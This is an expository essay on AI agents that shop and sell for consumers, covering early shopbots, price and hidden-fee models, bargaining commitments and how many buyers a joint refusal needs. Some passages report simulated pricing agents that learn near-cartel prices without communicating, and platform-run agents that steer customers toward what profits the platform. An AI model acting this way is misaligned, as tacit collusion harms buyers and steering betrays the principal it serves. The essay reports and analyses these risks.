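# AI Agents That Buy and Sell for Consumers: How They Behave in Markets and Whether They Can Coordinate or Refuse Together

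## What it means for software to buy and sell on a person's behalf

A buying agent is an AI system that searches, bargains or pays for a buyer. A selling agent sets prices, makes offers or bargains for a seller. Simple versions of both have existed since the 1990s, when programs first collected prices from online shops. Agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also read a shop's pages roughly as a person would, take instructions in ordinary words and, in some cases, complete the purchase. Economists and computer scientists study these agents because prices and the split of gains may change when many people let software shop for them.

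### Renting a car through an agent

Suppose a traveller needs a car at Denver airport for a week. She tells an AI assistant that she wants an automatic with room for four and will pay no more than $400. The assistant is her buying agent, and she is its principal, the person or firm an agent acts for. The rental company is also a principal if it has a selling agent that quotes prices. The company that runs the traveller's agent is its operator, and it runs the same agent for many other people. Operators often depend on other companies. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of payments between AI agents, describes delegation in layers, where an agent may rely on one firm's model, another firm's data and sometimes a third firm's agent.

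An agent's mandate is what the traveller has authorised it to do. Under an advisory mandate, the agent comes back with three offers and she books one herself, while under an executing mandate it books the car and charges her card. Mistakes are more serious under an executing mandate, because a bad booking costs her money and a bad recommendation only wastes a minute of reading. An executing mandate also lets the agent make offers that bind her when it negotiates. Many people stop at advice. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of American adults have used AI for some shopping task but only 23 percent trust it to handle the transaction.

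It also matters whether one side of the market has agents or both. If only the travellers have them, the agents read the same posted prices a person could, but faster and from more companies. If the rental companies have agents too, those agents can tailor a price to the buyer. A selling agent may quote one price to an agent that is comparing twenty companies and another to a person who has opened a single website, and it can revise both within seconds of a rival's price change.

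### From price lists to agents that pay

The first widely known shopping bot, BargainFinder, appeared on 30 June 1995. It took the title of a music CD, requested the price from nine online shops and listed the answers. *Agent-mediated electronic commerce* (Guttman, Moukas and Maes, 1998) reports that a third of the shops blocked it because they did not want to compete on price alone, while about as many little-known shops asked to join. A successor called Jango avoided the blocking by sending each request from the shopper's own browser, so shops saw what looked like an ordinary customer. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers still disagree about admitting agents and that Amazon blocks those of other companies.

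These programs did not understand what they read. *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) describes how one of them, ShopBot, learned to use a new shop's website. It first searched for a nonsense product name to learn what a "not found" page looked like. Then it searched for popular products and looked for the repeated page layout that marked a listing. This worked for software and CDs, but an expert had to write a description of each new product category, and ShopBot only reported prices to the user. By January 1999, shoppers could use commercial bots such as MySimon. In an example from the Los Angeles Times (1999), MySimon found 11 other stores selling a Pokémon cartridge that Toys R Us listed at $29.99.

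Even the modest help of price-comparison sites changed where people shopped. In *Does Information Undermine Brand?* (2003), Waldfogel and Chen followed more than 30,000 households over 13 months in 1998 and 1999 and found that people who started using these sites cut their shopping at branded web retailers by about a tenth.

Sellers also automated their pricing. When a customer showed interest in a book at the bookseller Books.com, a program checked the price at Amazon, Borders and Barnes & Noble and undercut the lowest, typically by 1 percent of the retail price. Greenwald and Kephart described this early selling agent in their 1999 paper *Shopbots and Pricebots* and expected many more to follow.

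*Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996), from the MIT Media Lab, presented a website where people created software agents to buy from and sell to one another. A seller entered a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and chose how quickly the asking price should fall. Buyers did the reverse, with offers that rose toward a highest acceptable price. Users could require their own approval before a deal became final, an early version of the distinction between an advisory and an executing mandate. They still had to exchange the goods and money themselves.

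On 30 October 1996 the laboratory tried a simplified version on 171 visitors to a symposium, giving them some objects and play money they could exchange for wine at the end of the day. In six hours the participants created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals, as Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. Some people's agents bought more than their owners could pay for, partly because each agent had its own price limit but no information about the owner's total budget. The designers had simplified the agents after early testers were uneasy about delegating to software they could not predict. They concluded that trust would limit such agents more than technology would, and the gap between 54 and 23 percent thirty years later suggests they were at least partly right.

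A conventional recommendation system handles one kind of input for one kind of choice, whereas an agent built on a language model can accept any request a person can put into words. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that this flexibility creates two new sources of error. The agent may misread what the person states, or the person may fail to state everything she cares about. A traveller, for example, might not think to say that she would refuse a car rental lot forty minutes from the terminal.

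### Who gains from a deal, in small numbers

The traveller's limit of $400 is her reservation price, the most she would pay. The rental company's reservation price is the least it would accept, say $250, which covers the cost of supplying the car. Any price in between leaves both better off. At $320, her consumer surplus (what the car is worth to her minus what she pays) is $80, and the company gains $70. A lower price would shift some of this combined $150 gain from the company to her without increasing the total. She benefits from hiding her reservation price because a selling agent that learned it could ask for $399.

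Economists judge whether prices are too high by comparing them with a competitive benchmark, the price that would result if each seller independently chose its best price in a single round. In Greenwald and Kephart's model, this price depends on how many sellers' prices shoppers compare. For example, suppose five rental companies with costs of $250 serve 100 travellers who would each pay up to $400. The companies undercut one another down to $250 if every traveller compares all five prices, but they all charge $400 if every traveller chooses a company at random without comparing prices.

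If half of the travellers compare prices, a company that charges $400 still serves its 10 random visitors and makes 10 × $150 = $1,500. A company with the lowest price serves those 10 plus all 50 comparers, so at $275 it makes 60 × $25, which is also $1,500. Charging less than $275 would therefore earn less than charging $400. No single price above $275 is stable, because a company that can predict its rivals' prices can gain by charging a dollar less. In the benchmark, each company instead picks a price at random between $275 and $400, with chances that make every price in the range equally profitable on average. The five companies together then earn $7,500, so the average traveller pays $325. Shoppers who compare also lower prices for those who do not, and if three-quarters of the travellers compare, the average falls to $287.50.

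Greenwald and Kephart call the $400 outcome, where no customers compare prices, tacit collusion. The term is more useful if it means that companies keep prices above the competitive benchmark without communicating an agreement. The $400 price doesn't fit that definition because it is each company's best independent choice. The same price would be suspicious if half the customers compared prices.

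Buyer power is the ability of a buyer or group of buyers to obtain better terms by withholding demand. Suppose a company has 50 customers at $320 each, must charge them all the same price and cannot replace those who leave. Losing one customer costs it $70 in profit, which it will hardly notice. If a group demands $290 and threatens to leave together, the company earns $40 from each of the 50 customers, or $2,000, by giving in, and $70 from each customer who stays if it refuses. Giving in is more profitable once at least 22 customers are ready to leave. Any joint refusal therefore depends on whether each of the 22 would really stay away when buying anyway gets that person a car today.

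### Four ways for many agents to act alike

Twenty-two buying agents might turn down the same offer, or five selling agents might hold the same high price, for quite different reasons.

- With messages and agreement, the agents or their principals communicate and settle on what to do, which in the case of prices or terms is explicit collusion.
- With tacit learning, no one sends a message, but each agent adjusts to how the others have responded in the past.
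- With a shared model, the agents need not react to one another at all, because the same model tends to give similar answers to similar questions.
- With a common operator, one company sets a policy that the agents of all its users follow.

A marketplace can prevent agents from coordinating through messages by limiting what they can send. Kasbah's trial version had only two kinds of message, a request for a price and a binding offer, and no broadcasts. Two buying agents could not use these messages to agree on a boycott.

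Selling agents can learn to sustain higher profits without communicating. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated five selling agents that could not communicate. Agents that computed the one-round benchmark earned 0.0129 each, on a scale where a full cartel would earn 0.05. Much cruder agents, which had no information about competitors and kept moving their price in one direction until profit fell, then reversed, earned 0.0387. But these higher profits were fragile. When one agent looked at its rivals' prices and undercut them, it earned 0.0690, while the other four dropped to 0.0225.

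A more robust result came from two agents trained by Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates from experience how much future profit each price will bring, given its rival's current price. When the training gave enough weight to future profit, the agents settled into short price wars that ended while prices were still high. They earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, together about 97 percent of what two cartel members would have made. The researchers had not programmed either agent to cooperate. However, the learned policies kept fluctuating and did not fully converge, and the researchers had achieved this result only with two sellers.

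Economists use the term correlated choice when agents make similar decisions because they share a model or instructions, without communicating. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) asks whether demand across the whole market becomes less varied when language models choose for people, and proposes diversification among agents as one remedy. Correlated choice can look like a concerted refusal, in which several agents decline the same seller or terms in order to change them. If a widely used model rates prepaid-fuel contracts poorly, a rental company that insists on them loses many customers, even though no agent was trying to change the contract.

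A common operator can supply that purpose by instructing its agents to reject prepaid fuel until the companies drop it, and it can reverse the instruction the next morning. The operator need not have built the model its agents run on. It may use several models, and other operators may license the same ones. Kasbah was a small-scale example of a common operator, since every user chose from one standard set of agents that the laboratory had written.

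Agents can also act alike because the people they represent do. During the 1996 trial, someone spread a false rumour that everyone present would receive a free watch. People hurried to change the limits on their watch-buying agents, and the price of watches collapsed, then recovered when participants learned the truth. Someone looking only at that afternoon's prices might think the buyers had organised a boycott.

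### The hope of cheaper markets, and who might capture it

The main economic case for such agents is that they could lower transaction costs, the costs of using a market. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs explain much about why firms exist and how people organise trade. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, trace them to learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Software may soon do all of this at very low cost. The saving would be largest where people now hire an intermediary or give up, as in housing, insurance and job search.

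People have little time to haggle, and the other side knows it. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start months early, negotiate with many sellers at once and keep going. Its operator could also pool experience from millions of transactions, which would give someone who rents a car once a year the bargaining position of someone who rents one every day. Agents may also resist advertising and confusing contracts better than people do, which would remove profits that depend on customers' mistakes.

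The same paper treats the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. Economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, and it largely did not. Sellers may respond to better search with more elaborate pricing, and applications or enquiries that are easy to send may overwhelm the people who have to read them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes a trade-off between the gains from automation and the costs of trust. This seems right for the traveller too, since an hour saved on searching is worth little if she spends it checking the agent's work.

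One fear is that the agent serves someone other than the customer. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user carries from site to site, with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The bowling-shoe agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer customers towards what profits the platform, and they may never notice. For example, an assistant on a booking site can be accurate about every car it shows while omitting a cheaper company. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi told LaMontagne that which kind prevails depends on what firms build and what access regulators protect, and that those decisions will be hard to reverse "once defaults are set."

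Collusion is a second fear, and early simulations give it some basis, since sellers could adopt pricing software independently and still end up with prices well above the benchmark. Buying agents could resist by refusing together, but a group strong enough to discipline a rental company would probably need a common operator, which raises the third fear, concentrated power. A few companies control the computing power, data and distribution behind the leading models. If a firm must own its model to build successful agents, Shahidi and colleagues expect the agent business to become as concentrated as the model business.

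Kephart and colleagues worked out an extreme case of such an intermediary, a shopbot that is the only practical source of price information and charges for each quote. It charges little for the second quote, so nearly every buyer compares two sellers, and competition drives the sellers' prices down almost to cost. The shopbot can then collect, through its fees, nearly all of the difference between that price and what the product is worth to the buyer. In the rental example, the car would cost about $250 and the information almost $150, leaving the traveller and the company with almost no gain from the deal. The only limit on the shopbot's fee is the cost of finding prices some other way.

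## Economic models of prices when some consumers delegate

Agents that compare prices can make rental cars cheaper for everyone, as in Greenwald and Kephart's model. But when a traveller's agent avoids a hidden fee, other people may pay more, because the company relied on that fee and may recover the money by raising the daily rate. Economists have modelled both effects. Their results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about where sellers' profits come from and what mistakes people make when they shop for themselves.

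### When one customer's saving is another's bill

Many products have a headline price and an extra charge that only some customers pay, such as a bank's overdraft fee. Competition can lead customers who pay the charge to subsidise those who avoid it, according to the models in Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) and Armstrong and Vickers's *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (2012).

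Suppose a rental costs the company $80 a day to provide, and the booking form includes a pre-ticked extra that adds $10 and costs the company nothing to supply. If everyone overlooks the box and competition leaves the companies with zero profit, the headline price is $70 and everyone pays $80. Now half of the customers get agents that untick the box. At a headline price of $70, the company would collect an average of only $75 per rental, so the headline price has to rise to $75. Customers with agents pay $75 and the rest pay $85. Each agent avoids a $10 fee, but its customer is only $5 better off because the headline price rose by $5, and each customer without an agent is $5 worse off.

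If the cost is *c*, the fee is *f* and a share *a* of customers avoid the fee, the zero-profit headline price *H* satisfies *H* + (1 − *a*) × *f* = *c*. Without any avoidance, the headline price would be *c* − *f*, so avoidance raises it by *a* × *f*. Each customer who avoids the fee gains (1 − *a*) × *f*, and each of the others loses *a* × *f*. Early adopters do best because the gain shrinks as more customers avoid the fee. With a $10 fee, if one customer in ten has an agent, that customer gains $9 and each of the others loses $1. If nine in ten have one, they gain $1 each and the remaining customer loses $9.

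When every customer has an agent, they all pay $80, the same as when no one had one. Yet each customer still pays $10 less with an agent than without one, however many others have one. If the agent costs $2 per rental, every customer will want it, and they will all end up $2 worse off than if no one had one.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, apply this rule to a rental contract with similar numbers, which they then test in a simulated market. The rule needs several assumptions:

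- Competition keeps profits at zero. A company that earned a comfortable margin might absorb part of the lost fee to avoid losing customers.
- The fee stays at $10. If the companies doubled it for the half who still pay, the headline price would go back to $70 and customers without agents would pay $90. If they abolished it, everyone would pay $80.
- Sellers cannot tell who has an agent. If they could, they would quote $80 to agents and $70 plus the fee to everyone else, and again all would pay $80.
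- Agents do not change how many people rent or what it costs to serve them.

The fee in the formula is the profit margin on the extra. If the extra cost the company $4 to supply, only $6 of each $10 fee would help pay for the car, and the headline price would rise by $3 at half adoption. Customers who avoided the fee before they had an agent don't count towards the adopting share.

Gabaix and Laibson argue that a rival would not win the customers who are paying $85 by advertising a price of $80 with no hidden fee. A customer who learns about the fee from the advertisement also learns to avoid it, and would then rather pay $75 at the company with the hidden fee. A customer who does not learn about the fee sees only that $80 is more than $75.

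This argument is weaker when people know about a fee but still fail to avoid it, for instance because cancelling takes a phone call. Such customers would switch to the $80 company. Huang and Xiao found that a fee-free company could win business from their simulated renters even before anyone had an assistant. They therefore treat the contract with fees as a starting point that competition may undo. That seems to me the right way to read the theory too, since its warning about the cross-subsidy applies to markets where hidden fees are stable.

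### One price for people and agents

Delegation can transfer surplus between people with and without agents even when there is no hidden fee. Delaprez and Hortaçsu (2026), in *The Welfare Impact of Delegating Choice to Large Language Models*, study two sellers that set prices once, in a market where some consumers let a language model choose. According to Huang and Xiao's summary, the transfer occurs because both groups face the same price.

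When some customers delegate, the price can change even for those who still choose for themselves. Suppose two rental companies each have 50 customers and a cost of $250 per car, and a company that raises its price by $1 loses 1.25 customers to its rival. The extra dollar brings in $50 from existing customers, so the company stops raising its price when it would also lose $50 in profit from departing customers, which happens at a margin of $40, or a price of $290. If half of the customers delegate to agents that respond twice as strongly to price, a $1 increase loses 1.875 customers, the margin falls to about $27, and everyone pays about $277, or $13 less. If the agents instead respond half as strongly as people, perhaps because they put more weight on reviews, everyone pays about $303, or $13 more.

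An agent can therefore help other buyers by being less willing to pay than its principal would be. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites earlier work by Dai and Koh in which choices that depart from people's preferences lower market prices. The principal may get a car she likes less, while other customers pay less.

### Cheaper search and better-informed search

Hadfield and Koh also expect that agents with lower search costs or more knowledge of the products could intensify competition. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) examine these two improvements separately in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*. In their model, lower search costs help consumers, but more informative search can hurt them.

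In the model, which is by a team at Microsoft, customers arrive one after another. A product is useful to a customer only if it passes a series of yes-or-no tests. She can check some of these before buying, such as whether the rental desk is open when she lands, but discovers others only afterwards, such as whether the car breaks down. In the simplest version, she scores each seller as *V* × *Q* − *P* − *c*/*π*. Here *V* is what a fully suitable product is worth to her, *Q* is the chance that it passes the later tests, *P* is the price, *c* is the cost of a check and *π* is the chance that the check succeeds. A $5 check that succeeds half the time counts as $10. She checks sellers in order, starting with the highest score, and buys the first product that passes. She stops if the next seller's score isn't positive.

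Later customers learn from these results. A good seller that fails its first few checks through bad luck can get such a low score that nobody checks it again, leaving it no chance to recover. Cheaper checks make such sellers worth another try. Lucier and colleagues simulated 15 sellers and 5,000 customers with fixed prices, and nearly all of the sellers survived when checks were cheapest. When checks cost more, customers should have kept checking most of the sellers that disappeared.

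If sellers can change their prices, they take back some of the saving. Lucier and colleagues prove that consumers gain from cheaper search, or at least don't lose, if all the surviving sellers are alike. How much consumers gain depends heavily on competition. In one of their examples, scaled to a product worth $100 to $110, a monopolist's customers face a $10 check that succeeds half the time. When the check becomes free, search costs fall by $20 per purchase, but the monopolist raises its price from $30 to $50 and so keeps the entire saving.

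More informative search can soften competition by ruling out rivals. In an example from Lucier and colleagues, two sellers have no production costs and customers can check products for free. A product must pass three tests to suit a customer. Almost every product passes the first, half pass the second and three-quarters pass the third. If customers can check only the first test before they buy, both sellers look suitable to almost everyone, and competition pushes the price down almost to zero. Three-eighths of purchases turn out well, so the average customer gains about $39 on the same scale.

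Now suppose agents can also check the second test. Both sellers pass for a quarter of customers, only one passes for half, and neither passes for the remaining quarter. A seller that passes has a suitable rival only half the time, so it can charge more, and the average sale price is about $50. Customers get products that suit them better, and the total gain per customer rises from $39 to $59. But sellers take $37.50 of that $59, leaving consumers with less than $22. The example shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. It is most likely where products differ in ways that rule them out for particular people.

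A separate problem arises if the market records only whether a customer rejected a product and not which test it failed. The more tests an agent runs, the less the next customer can learn from a bare rejection, and good sellers can disappear because of this. In the fixed-price simulation, when all five tests were run before purchase, an average of 13.3 sellers survived if the platform recorded each test result and 6.7 if it recorded only the overall result. Customers in the main simulation still benefited from more informative search under both kinds of record, although the loss of sellers reduced the gain.

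Lucier and colleagues assume that agents are loyal and that the feedback is truthful. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) models a market where sellers pay a platform to subsidize agents' inspections of their products. The platform makes the most profit when search is inefficient. It charges little to draw in more sellers, and the best ones all buy enough subsidy to make their inspection free. The agent then can't use the subsidies to tell the best sellers apart, and it inspects more products than would be best for society, even though each inspection looks like a bargain to the consumer.

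### Advice that is accurate and still does harm

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, assume that the AI knows exactly what each customer wants and ask whether it matters who makes the final choice. In their model, three sellers offer a premium, a standard and a basic product, each at a single price and with no production costs. A shopping platform hosts two of the sellers and earns a commission on their sales. Customers without AI see only those two sellers, while the AI can reach all three.

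When people in this model compare two products, they give full weight to whichever of price and quality differs more in proportion, and too little to the other. In the equilibria without AI or with an advisor, price differs more, so people undervalue extra quality.

Under what Guo and colleagues call assistance, the AI has an advisory mandate and shows each customer the two products that are truly best for her, and she chooses between them. Under delegation, the AI selects the best product and she only approves or declines it. The results would be the same under an executing mandate.

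Accurate advice can leave a customer worse off. In this illustrative example, the traveller values a premium car at $400, a standard car at $300 and a basic car at $200, but she gives quality only half its proper weight when price stands out. Without AI, she sees the premium car at $150 and the basic car at $60. The premium car's extra $200 of value feels like $100 to her, more than the $90 price difference, so she takes it and gains $250.

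An assistant now also shows her the standard car at $80, and competition lowers the premium car's price to $140. The assistant correctly ranks the premium car first, with a gain of $260, and the standard car second, with a gain of $220. But the premium car's extra $100 of value feels like only $50 to her, and it costs $60 more. She picks the standard car and ends up $30 worse off than before, even though the car she used to rent is still available and now cheaper. The assistant did not account for how she would react to seeing the two cars together.

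Consumers as a group can still gain from the assistant even if some lose in this way. Delegation removes the problem at any given prices, because the agent would pick the premium car.

Assistance can also raise prices. The assistant shows the standard product beside the premium one to some customers and beside the basic one to others, but the standard product's seller can set only one price. Cutting that price to win customers from the basic product would also give a discount to everyone comparing the standard product with the premium one, so the seller may prefer to give up the cheaper end of the market. If the platform previously hosted only the premium and standard products, the standard seller competed for customers at the cheaper end, and once it stops, the prices of both products rise. If the platform hosted the premium and basic products, the assistant adds a closer rival for each,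 and both prices fall.

Delegation changes prices in a different way, as the formulas in Guo and colleagues' paper show. Suppose the three products have qualities of 4, 3 and 1, and the amounts customers would pay for a unit of quality range from $0 to $100. The platform hosts the premium and standard products.

| | Premium price | Standard price | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, quality at full weight | $61.54 | $23.08 | $147 |
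| No AI, quality at half weight | $30.77 | $11.54 | $169 |
| Delegation | $60.34 | $20.69 | $148 |

If people already weigh quality properly, delegation lowers both prices slightly, because the agent adds the basic product as a competitor. If people give quality only half the weight they should, their focus on price forces sellers to compete hard before delegation. Agents that weigh quality correctly remove that pressure, and prices nearly double. Each agent makes the best choice for its customer at the new prices, but consumers are worse off on average than when they made their own mistakes at the old prices.

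The platform's interests don't reliably protect consumers. Once the AI can reach every product, the choice of which two to host no longer affects prices, so the platform does best by hosting the two that earn the most. Among the AI designs that Guo and colleagues can compare, none is better for the platform than delegation with the premium and standard products hosted. Yet that design can leave both the platform and consumers worse off than they would be under the platform's best arrangement without AI.

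### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

The most important difference between the models is where the savings come from. In the hidden-fee model, sellers earn no profit overall, so whatever adopters gain, other customers must lose. This resembles a rental company that loses money on its daily rate and makes it back on extras. In Greenwald and Kephart's model, sellers earn a profit, so more comparison can benefit every customer at the sellers' expense. A rental company that earns most of its profit from the daily rate is closer to this case.

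The models also differ in which consumer mistakes agents correct. People who overlook a fee help to pay for other customers' low headline price, while people who focus too much on price keep prices low for everyone, including themselves. Correcting either mistake removes a benefit, but who loses it depends on the mistake, so evidence that agents choose better than people is not enough to predict how prices will change.

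The effect of better-informed search on prices depends on how many suitable sellers remain after the agent has checked them. Agents that find several interchangeable rental cars at the airport will push prices down, but if each traveller's requirements leave only one company, that company can charge her almost as much as a monopolist would.

The models seem to disagree partly because they describe different groups. Guo and colleagues compare a market where everyone uses AI with one where nobody does, and Lucier and colleagues give all customers the same search costs. Neither result shows what happens to people without an agent, which is the main subject of the hidden-fee model and of Delaprez and Hortaçsu. In all of these models, each agent takes the posted prices as given and buys whatever suits its own principal best. None of the models lets agents jointly withhold demand to make a seller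 lower its price.

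## Economic models of holding out and refusing together

Refusing a price is likely to lower it only if the seller believes the buyer will go without rather than pay it. Economists have mostly studied this problem with two parties bargaining over one deal. Much of what they found also applies when many buyers refuse together, so this section starts with a single agent.

### An agent that cannot give way

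Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can announce that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, suggested that the buyer make the statement true by betting a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000.

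An agent can commit a buyer to a maximum price, as the bet does. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for months, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent may also be firmer than the party it represents because it has its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more credibly than the driver it insures, since it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

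Schelling also described how the tactic can fail. If the seller doesn't know about the limit, the buyer gains nothing by giving up flexibility. The seller may also have made its own commitment first, or it can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

A consumer can easily set a price limit for a buying agent but has more trouble convincing a seller that the limit will last. The traveller who values a rental car at $400 can tell her agent to pay no more than $280. If she can raise that limit from her phone in seconds, the rental company may wait for her to do it. Schelling's agent was in a strong position because nobody could reach the board in time. Software could have a similar effect by locking her limit for a day, provided that the company can verify the lock.

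Software makes it easier to choose how tough an agent is. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that a principal often wants an agent that is less desperate for a deal than she is, and that AI agents' preferences are more flexible than those of hired people. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) separate how much a principal loses from delay from the patience written into the agent's prompt. In their bargaining tests, the prompted patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus.

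### When both sides choose tough agents

If a tough agent wins better terms, the other side will want one too. *An Economy of AI Agents* proposes studying this as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. The chapter warns of a race to the bottom that destroys surplus, but only sketches the game.

In an invented example, the rental company's cost is $250, so a deal with the traveller creates $150 to share. Two flexible agents settle on $325. A tough buying agent pays at most $280, and a tough selling agent accepts at least $370.

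| | Flexible selling agent | Tough selling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible buying agent | Each side gains $75 | Traveller gains $30, company $120 |
| Tough buying agent | Traveller gains $120, company $30 | No deal |

Each side would like to be the only tough one. But if the company is certain to use a tough agent, the traveller does better with a flexible one, because $30 is better than nothing. Always being tough is therefore not stable for both sides in this example. If the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each picks a tough agent 60 percent of the time. Either kind of agent then gains $48 on average. In 36 percent of cases, both sides are tough and lose a deal worth $150.

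If commitments can lapse, the two sides might reach a deal late instead of never. In the model in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), both sides begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment expires, at a random time. Faster expiry makes the terms more equal. The delay would still be a problem for a consumer who needs a deal immediately, such as someone waiting at a rental desk.

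Agents may also learn to avoid trading too little. In *AI and Competition in Agentic Markets*, Calzolari (2026) simulated one buying agent and one selling agent that could each misstate how much they wanted to trade at a given price. In theory, the pair could settle on too little trade, but after repeated dealings they very often achieved the full possible gain. If a traveller rents only once a year, the agents have less chance to learn about each other.

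In other cases, the damage results from each party making its own best choice. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes two parties choosing agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong or a cheap model, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices, which shifts bargaining power in its favour. Whatever the other side does, the first party does best with the cheap model and the second with the cheap model plus the tool, so each receives a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, they receive 4.62 and 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party loses slightly and would have a reason to oppose it.

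Xie (2026) shows in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* that deals can fail even when both principals want the same moderate split. Suppose both mandates leave the traveller 20 percent of what the car is worth to her. The selling agent estimates that value at $420 and asks for $336. Her own agent estimates it at $380 and will pay at most $304. They do not trade, although any price between $250 and $400 would benefit both principals.

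Xie also finds that proof of restraint can lead both principals to relax their mandates. In one numerical example, buyers who cannot check the seller's pricing rule require a large share of the surplus, and the seller keeps its freedom to charge more. If the seller can prove that its agent follows a restrained rule, it adopts that rule and buyers require a smaller share. The seller's payoff rises from about 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. The proof helps because buyers were strict partly to protect themselves from a rule they could not see. It would not help if the two principals simply wanted incompatible shares.

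Principals can also limit an agent's power to act when talks fail. *Delegation and threat in bargaining* (Segendorff, 1998) models two nations whose agents negotiate over a public good. In the model, both nations do better if their agents cannot decide what each side will provide if talks fail.

### How many refusals it takes

In a hypothetical market, one seller faces 100 buyers, each with a buying agent. The product costs the seller $4 per unit and is worth $12 to every buyer. The seller can charge $10 or $6 but must charge everyone the same price. If every buyer purchases one unit, the seller's profit is $600 at the higher price (100 × $6) and $200 at the lower price (100 × $2).

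If *k* agents refuse to pay $10, the seller's profit at that price is (100 − *k*) × $6. Cutting the price to $6 becomes at least as profitable once *k*/100 reaches (10 − 6)/(10 − 4), or two-thirds, so a successful refusal takes 67 agents. In general, the required share is the price cut the buyers want divided by the seller's current profit per sale. A smaller group can win a smaller cut. If 25 agents refuse, for example, the seller earns $450 whether it keeps the price at $10 or sells to everyone at $8.50.

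Each agent's decision depends on how likely the refusal is to work. Buying at $10 gives its principal a guaranteed gain of $2. If the refusal succeeds, she buys at $6 and gains $6. Suppose she gains nothing if it fails. Refusing is then better than buying only if the chance of success is greater than one-third.

An agent needs more reason to join a refusal than its likely success, because its principal can benefit from other people's refusals. Suppose the seller counts the refusals before it sets the price. If at least 67 others refuse, the principal gets the $6 price whether or not her agent joins. Her agent's choice affects the price only if exactly 66 others refuse, and joining then raises her gain from $2 to $6. If fewer refuse, joining costs her $2. Joining therefore raises her expected gain only if the chance of exactly 66 other refusals is more than half the chance of fewer than 66.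 An agent that knows little about the other 99 would rarely have grounds to believe that.

As a result, the market is stable when nobody refuses, since a lone refuser would lose $2. It is also stable when exactly 67 refuse, since the $10 price would return if any one of them dropped out. A group of 80 can lose 13 members without bringing back the $10 price, so no single member gains anything by staying in it.

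A pledge that takes effect only if at least 67 agents sign it would remove most of the risk. If too few sign, everyone buys at $10 as before, so an agent loses nothing by signing, and its signature might be the one that brings the total to 67. The seller would still have to believe that the signatories will hold out.

That belief is harder to create if refusers can come back. If a failed refusal costs each principal only 50 cents in delay before she buys at $10, refusing is worthwhile when it has more than a one-in-nine chance of success. But a seller that expects refusers to return has little reason to cut its price. *Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017) accordingly assumes that users can wait until the supplier changes its terms, but adds that a supplier that expects a refusal might improve its terms in advance.

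Fu and Hu (2026), in *Strategic Buying Agents*, derive rules for when a single agent should buy and when it should wait for a lower price, which is a different problem from withholding demand to cause one. The agent must buy within a fixed period, and prices change for reasons outside its control. In their basic model, it buys once the price falls below a threshold that depends on the time left. They tested their rules on the price histories of 367 Amazon products and found them competitive. Language models did better when they chose one of these rules and estimated its inputs than when they decided directly whether to buy or wait.

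One agent following such a rule does not affect the price. But if 67 of the 100 agents in the example independently used a threshold of $6, they would create the same pressure as a coordinated refusal. The assumption that prices move on their own would then be false.

### Different prices, different buyers and rival sellers

The threshold of 67 depends on everyone paying the same price. If the seller can quote refusers a separate price, it gains $2 from each one it serves at $6 and keeps charging the others $10. Even a single agent with a believable limit could then get the discount. If 67 refuse, the seller earns 67 × $2 + 33 × $6 = $332 instead of $200, and the other 33 get no benefit. A seller can avoid pressure for individual discounts by committing to one price for everyone. Schelling observed that negotiators everywhere use the defence that a concession to one customer would have to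 go to everyone else.

Separate prices also help a seller break up a group whose members doubt one another. Suppose the seller privately offers one refuser a $9 price, which gives her a gain of $3. Holding out gives her $6 if the refusal succeeds and nothing if it fails, so she accepts if she thinks the chance of success is below one-half. Pooling purchases can make such offers harder to target. Gal and Elkin-Koren note that a seller facing one large virtual buyer cannot easily learn what each person would pay. They also warn that pooling could end the discounts some people now get because they are sensitive to price.

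When buyers value the product differently, a refusal may work with fewer people. Suppose 50 buyers value it at $12 and the other 50 at $8. At $10 the seller serves only the first 50 and makes a profit of $300, while at $6 it serves all 100 and makes $200. Only 17 buyers in the first group need to refuse the $10 price to make $6 more profitable, because the lower price also brings in the second group. Refusals by the second group have no effect, since those buyers would not have paid $10 anyway.

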